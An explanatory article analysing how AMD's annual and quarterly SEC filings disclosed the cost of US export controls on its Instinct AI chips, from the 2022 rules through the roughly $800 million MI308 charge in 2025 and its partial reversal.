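# How AMD's annual reports disclosed the cost of US AI-chip export controls

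## The export rules and the reports AMD has to file

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is a US company that designs processors, including a line of data-center AI chips called AMD Instinct. Since 2022, the US government has required AMD to get an export license, which is permission to ship a controlled product to a given customer or country, before selling the most powerful of these chips to China. Because AMD's shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange, it must tell investors what has hurt or could hurt its business. Its annual reports for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2024 described the export controls but gave no dollar figure for their cost. AMD first gave a figure in April 2025, in a short filing that estimated possible charges of about $800 million on the MI308, a chip it sold to China.

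The export rules had already been in force for two and a half years. The timing makes more sense given which chips they cover and when US securities and accounting rules require a company to quantify a risk.

### How a license requirement can work as a ban

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes export rules and decides on licenses. Its control list gives each type of controlled product a code called an export control classification number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090. If a chip fits that entry and the rules cover the customer or the destination, the seller needs a license from BIS before exporting it.

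The rules require a license and do not formally ban exports, but BIS announced in advance that it would review applications for AI chips bound for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning officials start from a refusal. Delay can do nearly as much damage as denial. AMD told investors in its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2024 that it now releases new Instinct chips every year, so a license that takes many months may arrive after the customer has bought something else. A license can also come with conditions that the seller cannot meet, a possibility AMD raised in its *2023 Annual Report on Form 10-K*.

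Outsiders have little means of checking how often any of this happens. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on its 2022 rule, one commenter asked that any published licensing data include applications that were pending, heading for refusal or approved with restrictive conditions. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that, with limited exceptions, the law requires it to withhold such information unless release is in the national interest. BIS can also impose a requirement by writing to a single company. In late August 2022, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and AMD received notices limiting their exports, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Investors who want to know how the controls affect AMD therefore depend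 heavily on what the company chooses or is required to file.

### The October 2022 and October 2023 rules

BIS released its first general rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022, and the 3A090 entry took effect two weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two conditions, and a chip needed a license for China only if it met both:

- **Interconnect speed.** The chip could exchange data with other chips, leaving out working memory, at a combined 600 gigabytes per second or more.
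- **Processing power.** The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying operations per second by bit length puts different formats on roughly the same scale. BIS gives the example that 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits reach the threshold, as do 300 trillion at 16 bits.

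Measuring interconnect speed was reasonable because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips have to pass results to each other. But because 3A090 covered only chips that met both conditions, a chip could have far more than 4,800 in processing power and still need no license under it, provided its maker kept the links below 600 gigabytes per second. A year later BIS wrote that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

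Its answer was the rule that it published on October 25, 2023, with effect from November 17. BIS dropped interconnect speed as a test, as a summary in the National Law Review points out. It kept processing power, tidied up the definition and renamed it total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Manufacturers usually count this step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet times the bit length. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

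BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), counting only dies that use modern non-planar transistors. Without it, a buyer could get around a limit on each chip by buying more, smaller chips. The two measures together sort data-center chips into tiers, and a chip belongs to a tier if it fits either of that tier's rows.

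| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full license requirement (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Full license requirement (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower tier (3A090.b) | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower tier (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for chips in the lower tier. The seller must have a written purchase order and send BIS a NAC notification, which BIS and other agencies have 25 calendar days to review. If they don't object, the seller can ship the chips to China without a license and need not notify BIS again for later shipments under the same order. The exception does not cover military customers. NAC is less demanding than licensing, but it can still end in a refusal, so a company that builds a lower-tier chip for China risks being unable to sell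 it there.

The 2022 rule concerned shipments to China. The 2023 rule extended the license requirement to a much longer list of countries, including all the D:5 countries, which are those under a US arms embargo, China among them. Sellers also need a license to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country, wherever it takes delivery, and BIS presumes denial for these sales too. (It presumes approval for most other customers in the newly added countries outside D:5.) BIS said it added the headquarters requirement because open-source reporting had identified Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centers abroad. Covering these customers makes the cost of the controls harder to measure, because AMD reports sales by billing location, the place to which it sends the invoice, and a blocked sale might not have appeared under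 China even if it had gone through.

### Two AMD chips under the rules

The MI250 and the MI210 show how the thresholds work because they use different numbers of the same compute die. AMD's white paper on their design describes two in the MI250 and one in the MI210.

AMD's brochure for the Instinct family gives the MI250 a peak speed of 362.1 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The TPP is then 362.1 × 16, or about 5,794, well over 4,800. That alone puts the MI250 under the full license requirement in the 2023 rule, whatever its density. It met the 2022 conditions too, though with nothing to spare on interconnect speed: the brochure lists six links of 100 gigabytes per second each, exactly 600 in total. (An earlier data sheet from AMD also has six links in its main table, but a footnote speaks of up to eight.)

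The MI210 runs at 181.0 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP 181.0 × 16, or 2,896. Its links total 300 gigabytes per second. It met neither of the 2022 conditions, so it needed no license under that version of 3A090. Under the 2023 rule, its TPP is below the 4,800 threshold, so its classification depends on its density, which is TPP divided by die area. Tom's Hardware estimated the area at 745 to 790 square millimeters in *AMD's Instinct MI250X OAM Card Pictured*, using photographs of a sister chip with the same dies, and called the estimate very rough. Those areas give a density between about 3.7 and 3.9, which is in the lower tier.

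The die size estimated from photographs is rough, but it is far from either size that would change how the rules treat the chip. The die would have to be larger than 1,810 square millimeters to drop out of the lower tier, or smaller than about 490 to reach the full license requirement.

In its 10-K for fiscal 2023, AMD listed the MI250 among the chips that need a license, but wrote only that coming revisions to the rule "may bring" the MI210 under NAC notification. By the calculation above, the published rule already did. AMD showed no calculation, so it is hard to tell whether it read the definitions differently or was being careful while BIS was still revising them. BIS issued corrections on April 4, 2024, an extract of which appears in Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). It amended the 3A090 entry again in February 2025 with a correction to its *Implementation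 of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). With the rules changing this way, a company that plans production many months ahead has to guess which restrictions will apply when its chips are ready.

### Where a cost can appear in AMD's filings

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies in the US, requires AMD to file three main reports. The 10-K is the annual report. A company of AMD's size must file it within 60 days of the end of its fiscal year, and an outside accounting firm audits the financial statements. The 10-Q is the quarterly report, due within 40 days of the end of each of the first three quarters, and its figures are unaudited. The 8-K reports an important event, usually within four business days. Some events require an 8-K, but a company can also file one voluntarily to get news to all investors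 at the same time.

In a 10-K, the cost of export controls can appear in the risk factors, management's discussion of the results, or the financial statements. These parts must meet quite different standards.

A risk factor describes something that could harm the business, and SEC rules do not require a dollar figure. Even a cost that AMD has already booked can appear in a risk factor without an amount. In AMD's 10-K for fiscal 2023, the risk factors begin on page 17 and the passage on export controls is on pages 33 and 34. A few pages before that passage, AMD warned that unsold inventory can lose value and mentioned charges it took in the third quarter of 2022, mainly on PC and gaming products, without giving the amount.

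Management's discussion, which starts on page 48 of the same document, has to explain why results changed. If a charge reduces profit by a material amount, which roughly means an amount a reasonable investor would care about, managers have to give the cause and normally the size. They also have to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. AMD's revenue in fiscal 2023 was $22.7 billion, so the company could include a few million dollars of stranded chips in its totals without reporting them separately and not break any rule.

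The financial statements begin on page 60, and accounting standards leave AMD less choice there. AMD has to value its inventory at cost or at the expected sale price minus selling costs, whichever is lower. Suppose it has built chips for Chinese customers, the US imposes a new license requirement, and no one else will buy those chips at the old price. AMD then has to write them down and record the difference as an inventory charge, which reduces gross profit. It also has to record a charge for chips or materials that it has firmly committed to buy and can no longer expect to sell without a loss.

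For other possible losses, such as from a lawsuit, the accounting treatment depends on how likely the loss is. A company books a loss that is probable and that it can reasonably estimate. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company must describe it in the notes to the accounts and give an estimate or a range, or state that it cannot make one. A general business risk, such as the chance that BIS will tighten its thresholds next year, triggers neither duty, and a warning without figures is enough. However, US courts have allowed investors to sue companies that warned a harm might happen when it already had.

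These reporting rules don't capture lost revenue well. A sale that AMD never made leaves no entry in its books. Managers may have to mention the closing of a market as a known trend, and SEC guidance favors giving numbers when they are readily available and would matter to investors, but AMD still has wide discretion over whether to estimate what it would have sold.

A 10-K may therefore lack a figure for export controls for several reasons. AMD may have had few chips on hand that only Chinese customers wanted, its losses may have been too small to list separately, or the damage may have been orders that never came. Those missing orders could be large and still not appear in the accounts. When the US imposed a new license requirement in April 2025, AMD held MI308 stock and purchase commitments, which it could value without estimating lost sales.

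## What the annual reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024 said

In all three 10-Ks, AMD's main warnings about export controls appear in one risk factor, under the same heading, which states that government actions and regulations "may limit our ability to export our products to certain customers". The risk factor grew from two paragraphs for fiscal 2022 to three for 2023 and four for 2024.

The products changed more than anything else. From fiscal 2023 they include some of AMD's Versal FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. AMD gained FPGAs when it bought the chipmaker Xilinx in February 2022.

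| Fiscal year | License needed | NAC notification needed | Destinations | Dollar figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MI250, MI250X | not mentioned | China and Russia | none |
| 2023 | MI250, MI300X, MI300A, MI388X; Versal VC2802, VE2802 | Versal VC2602, VE2602; possibly the MI210 | China, and customers outside the US with an ultimate parent in a D:5 country | none |
| 2024 | "certain" Instinct chips and Versal FPGAs | "certain" Versal FPGAs | as in 2023 | none |

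Each year, AMD stated the restrictions as fact but described their effects only as possible. It wrote that the controls "prevent us from shipping" the chips without a license, and that new trade measures "could result in lost sales". AMD did not say in this passage whether it had already lost sales.

### Fiscal 2022: one sentence, from a letter

In its annual report for fiscal 2022, AMD described the AI-chip controls in one sentence, saying that new BIS requirements stopped it from shipping the MI250 and MI250X to China and Russia without a license. It added that BIS might issue more. AMD didn't date the requirements, which could have come from either the letter BIS sent it in late August 2022 or the general rule of October 7.

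AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2022) for the quarter that ended on September 24 contains almost the same sentence. That doesn't settle the matter, because AMD filed the report after the October rule came out.

News reports from the time suggest that AMD was referring to the letter. In Reuters' *AMD says US told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022), published on August 31, an AMD spokesman said that new license requirements prevented shipments of the MI250 to China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants* relayed a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that AMD had told its Chinese operations about the requirement, and that it covered both the MI250 and the MI250X, the two chips in AMD's sentence. The destinations in that sentence also match the letter. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, described restrictions aimed at both China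 and Russia, whereas the October rule's license requirement for AI chips applied to China.

By the time AMD filed its annual report in late February 2023, the distinction between the letter and the October rule made little difference to what it could ship, because the MI250 also met the rule's conditions. The distinction mattered more to AMD's competitors, which the letter did not bind. According to Fox Business' *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on US chip and tool* (2022), the Commerce Department planned the October rule partly to apply the requirements in its letters to Nvidia and AMD across the whole industry.

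An AMD spokesman told Reuters that the company did not expect a material impact and believed that its older MI100 was unaffected. In September, AMD repeated to Fox Business that it foresaw no "material impact". By then, Nvidia had warned investors in an SEC filing that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. AMD did not include its assessment in the export risk factor of either the 10-Q or the 10-K, so investors who read only that passage learned of the restriction but not that AMD thought it minor.

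Evidence from the time supports AMD's assessment. Tom's Hardware noted that AMD sold few data-center AI chips then and that most went into supercomputers in the US and Europe. In the third quarter of 2022, AMD reported data-center revenue of $1.6 billion, up 45% from a year earlier, and credited the increase to its EPYC server processors, which are not AI chips.

The same quarterly report gives a rough idea of how large a charge had to be before AMD would mention it. To explain a fall in its gross margin, AMD cited $160 million of inventory, pricing and related reserves in its gaming and PC businesses, about 3% of the quarter's revenue. If the August letter had left AMD with a similar amount of MI250 stock it couldn't sell, AMD would very likely have had to explain that too.

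### Fiscal 2023: a list of part numbers

AMD filed its next annual report on January 31, 2024, three months after BIS rewrote the thresholds. The report now cited the October 2023 rule and listed, by part number, the chips that needed a license, including the MI300X and MI300A, which AMD had launched in December. In the report's letter to shareholders, chief executive Lisa Su forecast that the market for AI accelerators would be about $400 billion in 2027. AMD did not estimate in the letter or the risk factor how much of that market the controls would close to it.

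The list included the MI388X, a chip AMD had not announced. Tom's Hardware's *AMD lists mystery MI388X AI GPU in official docs* gave few details, describing it as a processor for AI and scientific computing that was probably made to one customer's requirements. The list omitted the MI250X, which AMD had named a year earlier. The MI250X is a faster version of the MI250, so if the MI250 was over the threshold, the MI250X was too. AMD may have stopped offering it or treated the two as one product.

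With the part numbers, investors could look up a chip's speed and compare it with the rule. They could also see how AMD interpreted the rule in a doubtful case, such as the MI210.

Besides refusals and delays by BIS, AMD described more ways in which the controls could hurt it. It said foreign governments might retaliate, and it added a warning about "deemed exports", the rule under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can count as exporting it. That could affect how AMD develops products as well as where it sells them. The cost would be spread through its research budget, so no one outside the company could identify it.

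In the most important addition, AMD warned that chips designed to stay below the thresholds might not succeed, because it had "no assurances BIS will agree" that they were exempt and because later rules might control them anyway.

### The MI309

On an earnings call in August 2023, Su called China a very important market and said AMD saw an opportunity to develop AI products for customers there that complied with the export controls, according to Fox Business' *AMD mulls making AI chip for China*. Two months later, BIS changed the rules that any such product would have to meet.

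In March 2024, *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip* (Lee and Hawkins, 2024) reported that AMD had asked the Commerce Department to clear a chip made for China. Unnamed sources called it the MI309. The chip was slower than those AMD sold elsewhere, and AMD had designed it to meet the restrictions, but officials told AMD that it was still too powerful to sell without a license. AMD did not immediately comment, and BIS declined to.

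This was not a license refusal. Lee and Hawkins did not know whether AMD would apply for a license, or who the Chinese customer was, which could have affected the outcome. But BIS had already said it would presume denial for sales of this kind, so the decision may well have ended AMD's chances of selling the product in China.

The date on which officials turned AMD down is not public, so it is unclear whether AMD's warning in the fiscal 2023 report, filed on January 31, 2024, was a good forecast or whether AMD was describing as a possibility something that had already happened. The news report came out five weeks after the filing, which is compatible with either.

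The fiscal 2024 report is harder to defend on this point. If the news report was right, the MI309 episode was about a year old by then. Yet AMD repeated its sentence about products below the thresholds word for word. It again wrote that it had "no assurances" that BIS would agree with it about such products, without indicating that BIS had once disagreed.

### Fiscal 2024: "certain" chips, and the MI308

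AMD filed its fiscal 2024 report in February 2025. The report still described the October 2023 rule and listed the same destinations, but it no longer gave part numbers. AMD wrote instead that the controls applied to "certain" Instinct chips and "certain" Versal FPGAs.

The change removed any mention of a possible NAC requirement for the MI210 and left FPGAs as the only products that AMD placed under NAC. Investors could not tell whether AMD had decided that the MI210 needed a full license, had decided that it needed neither a license nor NAC, or had stopped selling it in China.

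AMD gave no reason for changing the risk factor. It may have done so because its yearly releases of new Instinct chips would soon have put any list out of date, or because the previous list had drawn press attention to an unannounced product, but both explanations are guesses.

As the description of existing controls became less specific, AMD added a paragraph on controls that might follow. It warned that the US was likely to adopt further restrictions on AI chips, which might stop AMD from supplying "any or all customers in one or more markets", such as China. New rules could also disrupt the places where AMD makes, tests and stores its chips, and limit what buyers could do with them, including resale and repair. AMD would be at a disadvantage if competitors escaped the same restrictions. The warning fits the timing of a rule that BIS published in January 2025 to extend AI-chip licensing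 to most of the world, though the paragraph does not name it. The government dropped the rule that May.

AMD did not mention the MI308 in the risk factor either. According to Asia Times, the MI308 is an MI300 that AMD downgraded to stay within the US thresholds. That makes it the same sort of product as the MI309. There is no public confirmation of a link between the two, though AMD may have cut the MI309 down further and given it a new number.

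AMD has not given a clear date for the first MI308 sale, but it was almost certainly planning substantial sales by early 2025. In May, AMD forecast that the new license requirement for the chip would cost it $700 million of revenue in the second quarter alone, according to the summary in MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Advanced chips take months to manufacture and package, so to sell that much between April and June, AMD must almost certainly have committed to production before it filed its annual report in February.

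### The Chinese joint ventures

In all three years, the export risk factor begins with THATIC rather than AI chips. THATIC is AMD's abbreviation for Higon Information Technology, a Chinese company with which AMD owns two joint ventures. In June 2019, BIS put THATIC and the ventures on the Entity List, which names organizations that US companies need a license to supply with controlled goods or technology.

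This restriction is older than the AI-chip rules, and it depends on who the customer is, not on how fast the chip runs. It also affects a different source of income. AMD had licensed chip technology to the ventures in return for royalties and milestone payments, which are due when a project reaches an agreed stage. Elsewhere in its 2022 quarterly report, AMD warned that it might not receive the benefits it expected from the ventures, including future royalties and milestone payments.

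AMD kept receiving the money, however, and records it as a "licensing gain" on a separate line of its income statement. It recorded $8 million of royalties in the third quarter of 2022, up from $3 million a year earlier. The $97 million it recorded for the first nine months of 2022 included a milestone payment. The full-year gains were $34 million in 2023 and $48 million in 2024.

These sums are small for AMD. The 2023 gain equaled about 0.15% of that year's revenue. They are also income, so they don't measure what the Entity List cost AMD. That cost would be the income AMD might have earned by licensing further technology to the ventures if BIS had not listed them, and AMD gave no estimate of it in the export risk factor. However, AMD reported a few million dollars of Chinese royalties separately in the same years in which it gave no figure for the AI-chip sales that the controls had prevented.

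### Were the warnings too vague?

An investor who lost heavily on AMD shares in April 2025 might complain that the company's three previous annual reports gave too little warning. AMD's natural defense is that the AI-chip controls had caused it no material loss before then, so it had nothing to quantify.

That defense is convincing for fiscal 2022, because AMD sold few AI chips and had said publicly that the effect would not be material. Nvidia's $400 million warning shows that a company can estimate lost sales before they happen, but Nvidia had a large Chinese business to lose. At most, AMD could usefully have added a clause repeating that it expected no material effect.

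It is weaker for fiscal 2023. The controls now covered AMD's newest and most important AI chips from the moment they went on sale. AMD had no established Chinese revenue from those chips to lose, and probably little stock that the controls made unsellable, so "no material loss" may well have been true of the accounts. AMD may still have missed out on material sales. Lee and Hawkins wrote that it had less of a foothold in China's AI-chip market than Nvidia, so any estimate of those sales would be speculative, and AMD could reasonably have declined to give one.

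For fiscal 2024, the defense is mostly irrelevant, because a risk factor is supposed to warn of losses that have not happened yet. Under SEC rules, companies should explain how each risk affects them in particular and avoid warnings so general that any company could use them. By this time, AMD had almost certainly committed money to a chip whose main market was China and whose legality there depended on a threshold that BIS could change. It could have told investors this in one sentence without making a forecast or revealing a price or a customer.

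AMD warned in two successive reports that future regulations might control products designed to fall below the limits, and in April 2025 the government imposed a license requirement on such a product. A careful reader could have learned from those reports how AMD might lose money on a chip for China. But AMD did not say in the export risk factor that it had such a chip, or that hundreds of millions of dollars depended on it.

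## The 2025 charge on the MI308 and its partial reversal

AMD gave the first dollar figure in its *Form 8-K* (2025), dated April 15 and signed April 16. The US government had imposed a new license requirement that covered the MI308. AMD wrote that this might lead to charges of "up to approximately $800 million" for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. It expected to apply for licenses but gave no assurance that it would get them.

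AMD filed the notice voluntarily, under the heading "Other Events". Like the 2023 rule, the new requirement covered the D:5 countries and companies based in them. AMD did not estimate the sales it would lose, and it did not separate the chips it already held from those it had promised to buy.

### From a warning to a booked cost

AMD's first quarter ended on March 29, before the government imposed the new license requirement on the MI308, so AMD did not adjust its profit for that quarter. Instead, its 10-Q of May 7 described the requirement in a note on "subsequent events", which are events that happen after a quarter closes but before the company files its accounts. AMD still wrote that charges "may" result, but it made its estimate of about $800 million firmer by dropping the words "up to".

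AMD (2025) had already included the charge in the second-quarter forecast it published a day earlier. It expected a gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) of 43% with the charge and about 54% without it.

AMD booked a charge of about $800 million, the top of the range in the April notice, in the quarter that ended on June 28. AMD has not published the full cost of its MI308 inventory and commitments, so it is unclear whether it wrote off nearly all of them or only a part.

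### What the charge measures

AMD has to write inventory down when it expects to sell it for less than it cost. Under the inventory policy in its *Form 10-K/A* (2026), AMD bases that expectation on assumptions about future demand, selling prices and market conditions, and records the write-down in cost of sales. If AMD later sells the same inventory for more than the written-down value, it records the revenue with "a lower or no offsetting charge to cost of sales".

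In a hypothetical example, a chip costs AMD $60 to make and would normally sell for $100. AMD loses its only likely customer and writes the chip down to zero, which adds $60 to cost of sales. Two quarters later, it gets a license and sells the chip for $100. Because AMD has already recorded the chip's cost, it books a gross profit of $100 on the sale instead of the usual $40. Its gross profit over the whole period is still $40, the same as if it had never written the chip down. The reversal offsets the earlier loss, but it makes the quarter of the sale look unusually profitable.

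The charge includes purchase commitments because AMD designs chips and pays other companies to make them. AMD explained in the same 10-Q that its commitments are mainly for wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) and substrates (the bases on which they mount them). It cannot cancel these orders without significant penalties. At the end of March, AMD had $8.2 billion of purchase commitments of all kinds, including $5.6 billion due in the rest of 2025. If some of that material was useful only for the MI308, AMD faced a loss on it before taking delivery.

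All of this is stranded cost, meaning money that AMD had spent or promised to spend on products it no longer expected to sell at a profit. The charge does not measure lost sales. In the example, the charge is $60, but the missing sale is worth $100. The charge also excludes chips that AMD would have ordered and sold later in the year if the government had not acted, because AMD had not yet committed any money to them. AMD made its forecasts of lost 2025 revenue separately, on a different basis.

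Adding the lost revenue to the stranded cost would count that cost twice. In the example, AMD would have made $40 on the chip without the license requirement. With the requirement and no later sale, AMD loses $60. The difference is $100, which equals the lost revenue and already includes the $60 of stranded cost.

### The second quarter of 2025

Second-quarter revenue was $7,685 million, so a charge of $800 million took away about 10.4 percentage points of gross margin. That agrees with the margins that AMD (2025) reported:

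- **With the charge:** gross profit of $3,326 million, or 43% of revenue.
- **Without the charge:** gross profit of $4,126 million, or 54% of revenue.

Both figures are non-GAAP, meaning they leave out certain items that US accounting rules (GAAP) require companies to count, such as employees' stock awards and the gradual write-off of assets from acquisitions. Under GAAP, the margin was 40% and would have been about 50% without the charge, the same as in the quarter before.

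AMD kept the $800 million charge in its main non-GAAP figures and gave the 54% margin as a further adjustment, so the headline non-GAAP margin it reported in August 2025 still reflected the export controls. It had treated a smaller inventory loss differently in 2024, when it excluded $65 million lost through an incident at a contract manufacturer.

AMD as a whole made a GAAP operating loss of $134 million. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of $666 million. The Data Center segment, which sells the Instinct chips, lost $155 million, after earning $743 million in the same quarter of 2024. Without the charge, the segment would have earned about $645 million, still less than a year earlier. In its 10-Q, AMD also attributed the segment's decline to higher research spending.

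Despite the charge, AMD's net income rose to $872 million from $265 million a year earlier, mainly because it released $853 million that it had set aside for a tax dispute, after the US tax authority accepted its case. AMD also reported record free cash flow for the quarter. Recording the charge did not use cash, because AMD had already paid for some of the stock and would pay for the rest under its supply contracts.

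The $800 million charge, for one product in one country, equals about 49% of AMD's 2024 net income of $1,641 million, but the charge is before tax and net income is after tax. At the 13% tax rate AMD applies to its non-GAAP results, the charge after tax is about $696 million, or about 42% of 2024 net income. Divided among about 1,630 million shares, including those AMD might have to issue to employees, that is about 43 cents per share. Neowin's *AMD's record Q2 profits tanked by US export controls fallout* gives the same per-share figure.

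The charge also makes later results look better by comparison. In its report on the second quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) said gross profit rose 103% from a year earlier, with a footnote about the $800 million charge. Adding the charge back to the 2025 figure reduces the increase to about 61%.

### Licenses, and a 15% share for the government

In July 2025, after the second quarter had ended but before it reported results, AMD said the Commerce Department had told it that its MI308 license applications would move forward for review. AMD still booked the full charge, which was reasonable because a review might not lead to a license. On August 5 the applications were still under review, and AMD left MI308 sales to China out of its third-quarter forecast. AMD warned in its second-quarter 10-Q that it might be unable to recover the $800 million if the government refused the licenses.

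Later in August, the Trump administration announced an arrangement under which AMD and Nvidia would pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed AI-chip sales to China. AMD had not mentioned such a payment in its second-quarter 10-Q. In its third-quarter 10-Q, it wrote that US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue, and that the government had not published a regulation to require it. AMD did not call the arrangement an agreement or state that it had promised to pay.

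AMD warned that any request for a share of its revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. The legal risk is real, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a payment made in order to export closely resembles such a tax. Without a published rule, investors also had difficulty telling when AMD would owe the money or how the company would account for it.

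AMD also reported in the same 10-Q that the government had granted it "some licenses" to ship the MI308 to certain customers based in China. AMD did not disclose how many licenses it had, who the customers were or how many chips they could buy. It said sales would also depend on customer demand and on China's own import controls.

Permission to sell did not produce immediate revenue. AMD (2025) reported no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter, and it did not reverse any of the charge that quarter. AMD began shipping under the licenses in the fourth quarter, at least six months after the government imposed the requirement.

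### The fourth quarter of 2025

In the fourth quarter, AMD reversed about $360 million of the original $800 million charge. AMD (2026) reported a net charge of about $440 million for the year. This may shrink further if AMD sells more of the inventory it wrote down, but the company has not published a breakdown of the $440 million.

AMD reported a non-GAAP gross margin of 57% for the quarter and said that it would have been about 55% without the reversal and about $390 million in MI308 sales to China. AMD subtracted $430 million from gross profit to calculate the lower margin. Getting 55% also requires subtracting the $390 million from revenue, as the last row of this table shows.

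| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Revenue ($ million) | Non-GAAP gross profit ($ million) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 10,270 | 5,855 | 57.0% |
| Without the reversal only | 10,270 | 5,495 | 53.5% |
| Without the reversal or the MI308 sales | 9,880 | 5,425 | 54.9% |

The figure in the middle row, which AMD did not publish, helps explain why the company removed both the reversal and the sales. The two belong together because the sales allowed AMD to recover the cost of the chips. Removing only the reversal would leave $390 million of revenue with its full cost set against it, making the margin look worse than that of AMD's other business. Removing both gives a fairer picture of the margin on everything else, and the result is consistent with the previous quarter's 54%.

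The table also shows that MI308 sales raised the margin only because AMD reversed part of the earlier write-down. Of the $430 million of gross profit that AMD removed, $360 million was the reversal. The other $70 million came from the sales, a margin of about 18%, which is a third of the margin on the rest of AMD's business. AMD has not explained why the margin on these sales was so low. Chinese customers may have paid less for a slower chip. If AMD counted a 15% payment to the government as a cost, that would have reduced gross profit by nearly $60 million, but AMD did not report doing so.

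The chips that AMD sold to China in the quarter also cannot account for the whole reversal. A gross profit of $70 million on $390 million of sales implies costs of about $320 million, and the reversal was $40 million more than that. At least that difference must have come from something else. AMD may have found that it would not lose money on some of its supplier commitments, or raised its estimate of what it could get for stock it still held. The published figures are rounded, so the $40 million is approximate.

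For the full year, the net charge lowered AMD's gross margin by about 1.3 points. It had a larger effect on the Data Center segment, whose revenue grew by 32% while its operating income rose by only 3%, from $3,482 million to $3,603 million. Without the $440 million net charge, the segment's operating income would have grown by about 16%. The export controls therefore explain much, but not all, of its weak profit growth.

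### The annual report for fiscal 2025

AMD filed its 10-K for fiscal 2025 on February 4, 2026. The export-control risk factor in AMD's *2025 Annual Report* is quite different from the previous three years' versions. It names the MI308 and gives the $800 million charge and the $360 million reversal. It also covers the licenses, the first shipments and the 15% that officials expected, for which the government had still not published a regulation. The passage used to begin with the Chinese joint ventures, which now come near the end.

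In its earlier annual reports, AMD had presented the effects of the controls only as possibilities. In this one, as in its second-quarter 10-Q, it stated as fact that the controls hurt its sales to Chinese customers and help Chinese chipmakers compete with it. It also warned that new controls on other products could leave it with more unsaleable stock and further charges.

AMD removed the sentence saying it had "no assurances" that BIS would agree with it about chips below the thresholds. It warned instead that such chips might fail because BIS "could determine they are subject to licensing requirements". This wording still presents a license requirement as a future possibility, although the government had imposed one on the MI308 less than a year before. AMD disclosed that requirement a few sentences later.

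AMD still wrote that the 2023 rule covers "certain" Instinct chips and "certain" Versal FPGAs, without giving part numbers. The risk factor includes the charge and the reversal but not the net figure of $440 million, which is in management's discussion of the results. There, AMD wrote that the net charge reduced both the company's gross margin and the Data Center segment's operating income. The discussion omits the $390 million of MI308 sales, which AMD had published in its earnings release the day before.

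AMD later amended the 10-K to fix an error unrelated to export controls. It had swapped two growth figures for its PC processors, and the corrected text says that unit shipments rose by 15% and the average selling price by 31%. Because the error was in management's discussion, AMD refiled that whole part, with the MI308 figures unchanged.

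## How much China revenue AMD lost, and what it has sold since

AMD's reported sales to China grew by almost half between 2022 and 2025, while the US was tightening its controls on AI chips. Each of AMD's 10-Ks breaks down revenue by billing location and counts Hong Kong as part of China. The 2025 figure is from that year's 10-K.

| Fiscal year | Sales billed to China and Hong Kong ($ million) | Share of AMD's revenue | Data Center revenue, all countries ($ million) |
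|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,207 | 22% | 6,043 |
| 2023 | 3,417 | 15% | 6,496 |
| 2024 | 6,231 | 24% | 12,579 |
| 2025 | 7,751 | 22% | 16,635 |

The China column covers everything AMD sells there, including PC, gaming, embedded and server chips that need no license. The Data Center column includes EPYC server processors as well as Instinct chips. AMD does not break down its China sales by segment, so these columns can't show how much it earned from AI chips in China.

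A billing address also doesn't show where a chip ends up. If a Chinese laptop maker pays for processors through Hong Kong, AMD counts the sale under China even if the laptops are sold in Europe. Chips that a Taiwanese manufacturer buys to build servers for a Chinese cloud company count under Taiwan. AMD billed $5.2 billion to Taiwan and $4.3 billion to Singapore in 2025, and an unknown part of that was for Chinese users.

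### Did the controls cost AMD little?

The controls could have cost AMD substantial revenue even though China's share of its revenue was about the same in 2025 as in 2022. The yearly changes in the table had other causes and are large enough to hide such a loss.

AMD's sales to China fell by $1.8 billion in 2023, the first full year of the controls. AMD had sold few AI chips anywhere in 2022, so losing Chinese buyers for them could explain only a small part of the drop. A slump in the PC market is a better explanation. Worldwide revenue in AMD's Client segment, which sells PC processors, fell by about a quarter in 2023, from $6.2 billion to $4.7 billion.

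In 2024, after BIS tightened the rule, AMD's sales to China rose by $2.8 billion, or 82%. The PC recovery probably helped, but Client revenue rose by only $2.4 billion worldwide. Unless AMD's PC sales fell outside China, other products must also have contributed, plausibly server processors, the MI308 or both.

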